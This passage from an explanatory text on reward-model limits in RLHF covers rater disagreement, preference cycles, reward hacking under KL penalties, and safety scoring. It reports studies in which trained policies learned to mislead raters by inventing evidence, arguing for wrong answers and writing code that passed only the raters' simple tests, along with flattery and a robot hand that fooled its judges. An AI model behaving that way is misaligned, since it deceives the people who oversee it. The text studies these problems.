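Tasks with checkable answers give the most dependable signal, because flattery can't change whether an answer passes a test. DeepSeek's Codeforces scores fell while its reward was still rising, and a developer can run such tests on every saved version of the policy. But these tests only reveal damage to the skills they cover, and programming problems would not have detected GPT-4o's flattery. Preventing that required people who knew what to look for and had the authority to stop a release. OpenAI afterwards adopted the rule that "personality and other behavioral issues should be launch blocking" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

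## Limits that a better reward model does not remove

The remedies in the previous section bring a reward model's scores closer to its raters' judgments. Even if the model predicted those judgments as well as possible, raters would still disagree with each other and make mistakes. Scoring errors too rare to show up in any test could still determine what the policy learns, and a safety score would still cover only one response at a time.

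### When people want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For the rest, knowing about it may determine whether they can afford to go.

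Suppose answer A leaves the grant out and answer B mentions it. In this invented example, 60% of users benefit more from A, by 1 unit, and 40% benefit more from B, by 5 units. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1, or 1.4 units. But if all users choose the answer that benefits them more, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. More comparisons would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't reverse the ranking, because each one records which answer a user preferred and not by how much.

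People choose more consistently when they care more, so inconsistency in their choices can reveal some of the missing information. If each user's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, with benefit as the score, the majority would pick A only 73% of the time, while the minority would pick B more than 99% of the time. A would then win 44% of the comparisons, and the fit would correctly favour B. But if the majority picked A more than about 83% of the time, A would win most comparisons and the fit would favour A. Raters who make few mistakes therefore reveal less about how much they care.

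Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the user's income. They proved that a Bradley–Terry fit handles it by applying a voting rule called Borda count, which ranks each response by its average chance of winning against the other candidates. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a network that can give any response any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version. At the best fit, changing one score slightly can't reduce the loss, and this implies that

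$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

where $z$ is a candidate drawn at random. The model's predicted average win rate for each response thus equals the actual one. The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Borda count can give odd results. Suppose readers rank the three responses to the man who wrote to his brother as follows.

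| Share of readers | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Warm letter | Letter with dates | Question |
| 25% | Warm letter | Question | Letter with dates |
| 40% | Letter with dates | Question | Warm letter |

The warm letter wins 60% of its comparisons with either rival. The letter with dates wins 40% against the warm letter and 75% against the question, an average of 57.5%, so the warm letter scores highest. Adding a paraphrase of the question to the candidates leaves the warm letter's average at 60% but raises the average for the letter with dates to (40 + 75 + 75)/3, or 63.3%. The letter with dates now scores highest, although no reader has changed their mind.

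Halpern and colleagues note that language models often produce such near-duplicates, because their responses cluster around a few ideas. They also note that many developers reduce the labels for each pair to a majority verdict before fitting. This changes the voting rule to one that ranks responses by the number of rivals they beat, and under that rule the warm letter wins with or without the paraphrase. Borda count tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable, which its critics say means bland ones. A developer who decides how to process the labels is also choosing between these rules, perhaps without realising it.

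The ranking matches average benefit if people's disagreements are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that without these assumptions, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it gets.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can cost. They measure benefit from 0 to 1 and write a number, here called $b$, for how consistently raters choose. When $b$ is 10, a rater picks a response that is better by a tenth of the scale 73% of the time. If each rater makes one comparison, then for any training method there is some population in which the best possible average benefit exceeds what the method achieves by a factor of at least

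$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

or about 5 when $b$ is 10. Nash learning from human feedback comes close to this limit. It has no scalar reward and instead trains a policy to do well in comparisons against any rival policy. Ordinary training with a reward model and a limit on the KL divergence can do much worse, with a factor that grows exponentially in $b$. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller.

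### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that A beats B is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s$ is a sign that the response divides raters. A developer can then use a low percentile of the distribution as the reward, so that a response scores well only if few raters would object to it.

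One test trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, without labels showing which comparisons were which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into a harmful answer. Scoring responses by the first percentile of a predicted distribution reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This method is useful when nobody recorded why raters chose as they did. But the test measured only the reward models, not policies trained with them, and the disagreement in the data came from two sets of instructions rather than from people with different interests.

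A spread of scores also can't restore information missing from the comparisons. In the Pell Grant example, A wins 60% of the time, and the formula gives a probability above 50% only if A's mean is higher than B's. The mean therefore still favours the wrong answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds labels for single responses, and in a simulation this recovered both the means and the spreads better. That makes sense, because asking people which response they prefer doesn't show how much they care. Numerical ratings are one way to find out, but *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) warns that people find them harder to give and calibrate them poorly.

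### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose the readers of the letters split into three equal groups. The first group ranks the warm letter first, the letter with dates second, and the question third. The second group ranks them dates, question, warm, and the third ranks them question, warm, dates. Each reader is consistent, but two thirds of readers prefer warm to dates, two thirds prefer dates to question, and two thirds prefer question to warm.

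No set of scores fits these majorities, because the warm letter would have to score higher than itself. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) states the general condition that the log-odds must add up to zero around every cycle, as differences between scores always do. Here the log-odds of each majority are log 2, or 0.69, and the three add up to 2.08. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, which hides the disagreement. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if no response beats every other by a majority, there must be a cycle.

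A reward model that compares pairs of responses can represent a cycle. The one that Umer and colleagues used represents each response as a set of arrows, one for each dimension of quality, each in its own plane. With a single plane and arrows of equal length, a comparison depends on the sine of the angle between the two arrows. Three arrows 120 degrees apart each beat the next by the same amount, like the three responses above. The model processes each response only once, whereas *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) finds that the number of evaluations in earlier pairwise models grows with the square of the number of responses.

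Representing cycles did not improve policies by itself. Umer and colleagues report results for two older training methods, each used with this kind of reward model and with an ordinary scalar one. The scalar model gave the higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 in all four comparisons, for example 42.6% against 39.5%. The gains described earlier came only with their own training method. AlpacaEval 2.0 also uses a single language model as its judge, so it can't measure whether a policy serves people who disagree with each other.

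Language models used as judges can also produce preference cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that these cycles may come from several coherent rankings within one model, which appear inconsistent only when pooled. If so, replacing human raters with a single model doesn't necessarily remove the problem of combining different preferences.

### Labels record what raters believe

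A rater who accepts a wrong answer gives it a good label, and an accurate reward model will then predict that label. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on such approval makes wrong answers more convincing.

In one task, a policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models. They fitted one to human judgments of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the other task, a policy wrote programs. The researchers had too few human judgments to fit a reward model for this task, so they gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests available. This reward imitated the raters, who mostly checked programs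 with a few simple tests of their own. Both policies had 7 billion parameters.

The researchers then hired 35 people experienced in reading tasks and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. The judges had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, earned more for correct judgments, and didn't know which policy had produced each answer.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' errors, before and after (%) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after (%) |
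|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, answers were hardly more often correct after training, but raters approved of them more. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance at judging between the two answers. They used the full three minutes both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so reduced effort does not explain their errors. The trained policies invented more plausible evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' simple tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the answers improved and wrong ones misled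 raters far less often.

The time limit probably explains part of the effect, because nobody can read a 5,000-token passage carefully in three minutes. However, the task-specific reward model was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit, and it produced the larger increase in errors. The programming result shows what happens when a policy trains on a shortcut that raters use, but it does not show that a learned reward model would have learned the same shortcut. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a simulated marketplace. After training on feedback, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and misleading half-truths all became more common.

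### What assistance for raters has changed

The obvious remedy is to help raters check the answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. A language model with a search engine correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters.

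The people were still more accurate than the model on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, with 71.3% correct compared with the model's 60.5%. Leaving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Also showing them the search results and quotations that the model had found raised it to 91.3%.

When raters saw the model's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence, they did better on sentences the model had judged correctly and worse on the others, with no significant overall gain. In a later round, raters had improved so much with practice that the evidence alone no longer helped, and seeing the model's verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

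Assistance can therefore reduce rater error, but it has to suit the raters and be retested as the raters improve. Jain and colleagues also chose a task with fairly clear right answers. Raters can use a search engine to check a date or a quotation, but not to find out whether a letter will start a quarrel. The sentences came from ordinary Gemini responses, whereas the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment judged the output of a policy trained to win approval. A policy trained against assisted raters might learn to choose evidence that looks convincing in a search result, which Jain and colleagues didn't test.

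### When a tiny average error is enough

Developers measure a reward model's error on a sample of responses, but training pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring responses, which the sample may not contain. Suppose a reward model correctly scores all but one of a million possible responses and overrates that one by 100 points. Its average error is 0.0001, too small for any realistic test to detect. If the mistaken score is the highest, the policy can learn to write that response every time.

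An even lower average error would rule this out if every possible letter had at least a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the sample. Real letters are much rarer than that. For example, if each token of a 200-token letter has a probability of one half, the exact letter has a probability of about one in 10⁶⁰. Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this argument in 2024. If the distribution of training data is fixed and covers every possibility, a low enough error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed level of error, there are distributions on which a reward model reaches that level and training against it still produces a bad policy.

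The KL penalty discourages responses that the reference model rarely writes, but how much this helps depends on the penalty's strength, $\beta$. If the reference model would write a particular letter once in a million times, and that letter scores 1 point more than all the others, the best policy under the penalty would write it about 2% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1 and nearly always when $\beta$ is 0.04.

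Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that no KL penalty is strong enough when the rewards of the reference model's responses have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, by occasionally giving responses with enormous rewards. If those rewards come from errors in the reward model, the policy's responses may be no better than before.

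In each row of the table, the policy raises the probability of rewards above a threshold until they add at least 10 points to the average reward.

| Chance of a reward above $t$ | Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t^3$ (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| $1/t^3$ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9.9 |
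| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, aiming for rarer and larger rewards reduces the penalty for the same gain to almost nothing. The penalty works with the light tail because it stays about the same.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty leads to ever better responses if the errors and the true quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit.

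### Whether the assumptions hold

The heavy-tail assumption seems not to hold for the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested. They scored random strings of tokens with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and with Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. The score distributions looked roughly normal, except for Starling's on random strings, which was ambiguous. The best string they found in a direct search for high scores was not worth exploiting, since using it in 1% of responses would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward at a KL divergence of 13.35.

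Developers can also prevent the extreme case by limiting the reward, such as by using a safety probability or a rubric score that can't exceed 1. GRPO's normalisation has a similar effect. In a group of 16 responses, no response can have an advantage above about 3.9, however large its reward.

The reassuring result also assumes that the reward model's errors are independent of quality, which is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this assumption fails in practice, since over-optimisation still occurs with light-tailed reward models. In their example, the errors average zero at every level of quality. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exact except for responses within 1 point of average, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go mostly to near-average responses with large positive errors, so selecting for higher scores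 never raises average quality by more than about 1 point.

These theorems all describe what the highest-scoring policies could look like, and a few hundred updates may not produce such a policy. They show that neither a low test error nor a KL penalty guarantees that training will succeed, but they don't show that a given run will fail. Developers still have to look at the responses to find out whether it does.

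### One response under one set of guidelines

A safety reward model applies guidelines that particular people wrote, so even a perfect one would reproduce the guidelines' omissions and disputed choices. The problem of disagreement also returns when people write the guidelines. Halpern and colleagues observe that a list of principles for a model is itself a compromise between people with different values.

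The safety model's input is also limited. Suppose the man who wants control of his mother's savings never asks for a plan, but over several weeks asks what a power of attorney covers, how banks check a customer's wishes, and how to word a reassuring note to an elderly parent. People who look after a parent ask the same questions and deserve the same answers. The harm comes from how he combines the answers, so it isn't visible in any single response.

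If the safety model receives only the prompt and the response, it has to give the same score whoever is asking. Refusing everyone would usually be worse than answering everyone. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 people who ask are carers who each gain 1 unit from an answer, and the other person uses it to do 200 units of harm. Answering them all has a net benefit of 799 units, so scoring the answer as safe is correct, even though one person still does harm with it.

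Scoring the whole conversation helps if he asks everything in one conversation, but not if he starts new ones or uses another company's model. Catching him would then take information that a reward model doesn't have, such as patterns across an account or the bank's own checks on the transfer.

Missing information can also mislead raters about simpler tasks. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that people trained to grasp an object by judging flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as grasping it. Another camera angle might have solved that problem, but people scoring a response can't see how it will be used later.

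### Fundamental limits or engineering problems

Casper and colleagues call a problem fundamental if solving it would require a method other than reinforcement learning from human feedback. They classify these problems as fundamental: people can't judge difficult tasks well, policies can mislead them, and one reward function can't represent a diverse society. They consider careless mistakes and missing information tractable. In their 2026 survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue more broadly that any evaluator gives the same score to many different behaviours, and that a more capable policy is better at finding the bad ones among them.

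The work on assisted raters is the best evidence for treating these limits as engineering problems. Jain and colleagues found that people could still improve on the judgments of a model more accurate than they were, at least on factual claims, if they judged the right cases and saw the right evidence. In 2023, it was reasonable to doubt this. The result also fits Casper and colleagues' definition, because much of the improvement came from letting a model do most of the judging.

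For disagreement between people, the later results mostly support the pessimistic view. Gölz and colleagues' limit applies to every method that learns from one such comparison per person, so a larger network or a better loss can't remove it. Developers can collect ratings, record who gave each label, or train a separate policy for each group. But even with perfect measurements of everyone's benefit, somebody would have to decide whether 5 units for one student outweigh 1 unit each for several others. Adding up the units, as in the Pell Grant example, is one way to decide, but a reward model that applies this rule can't justify it.
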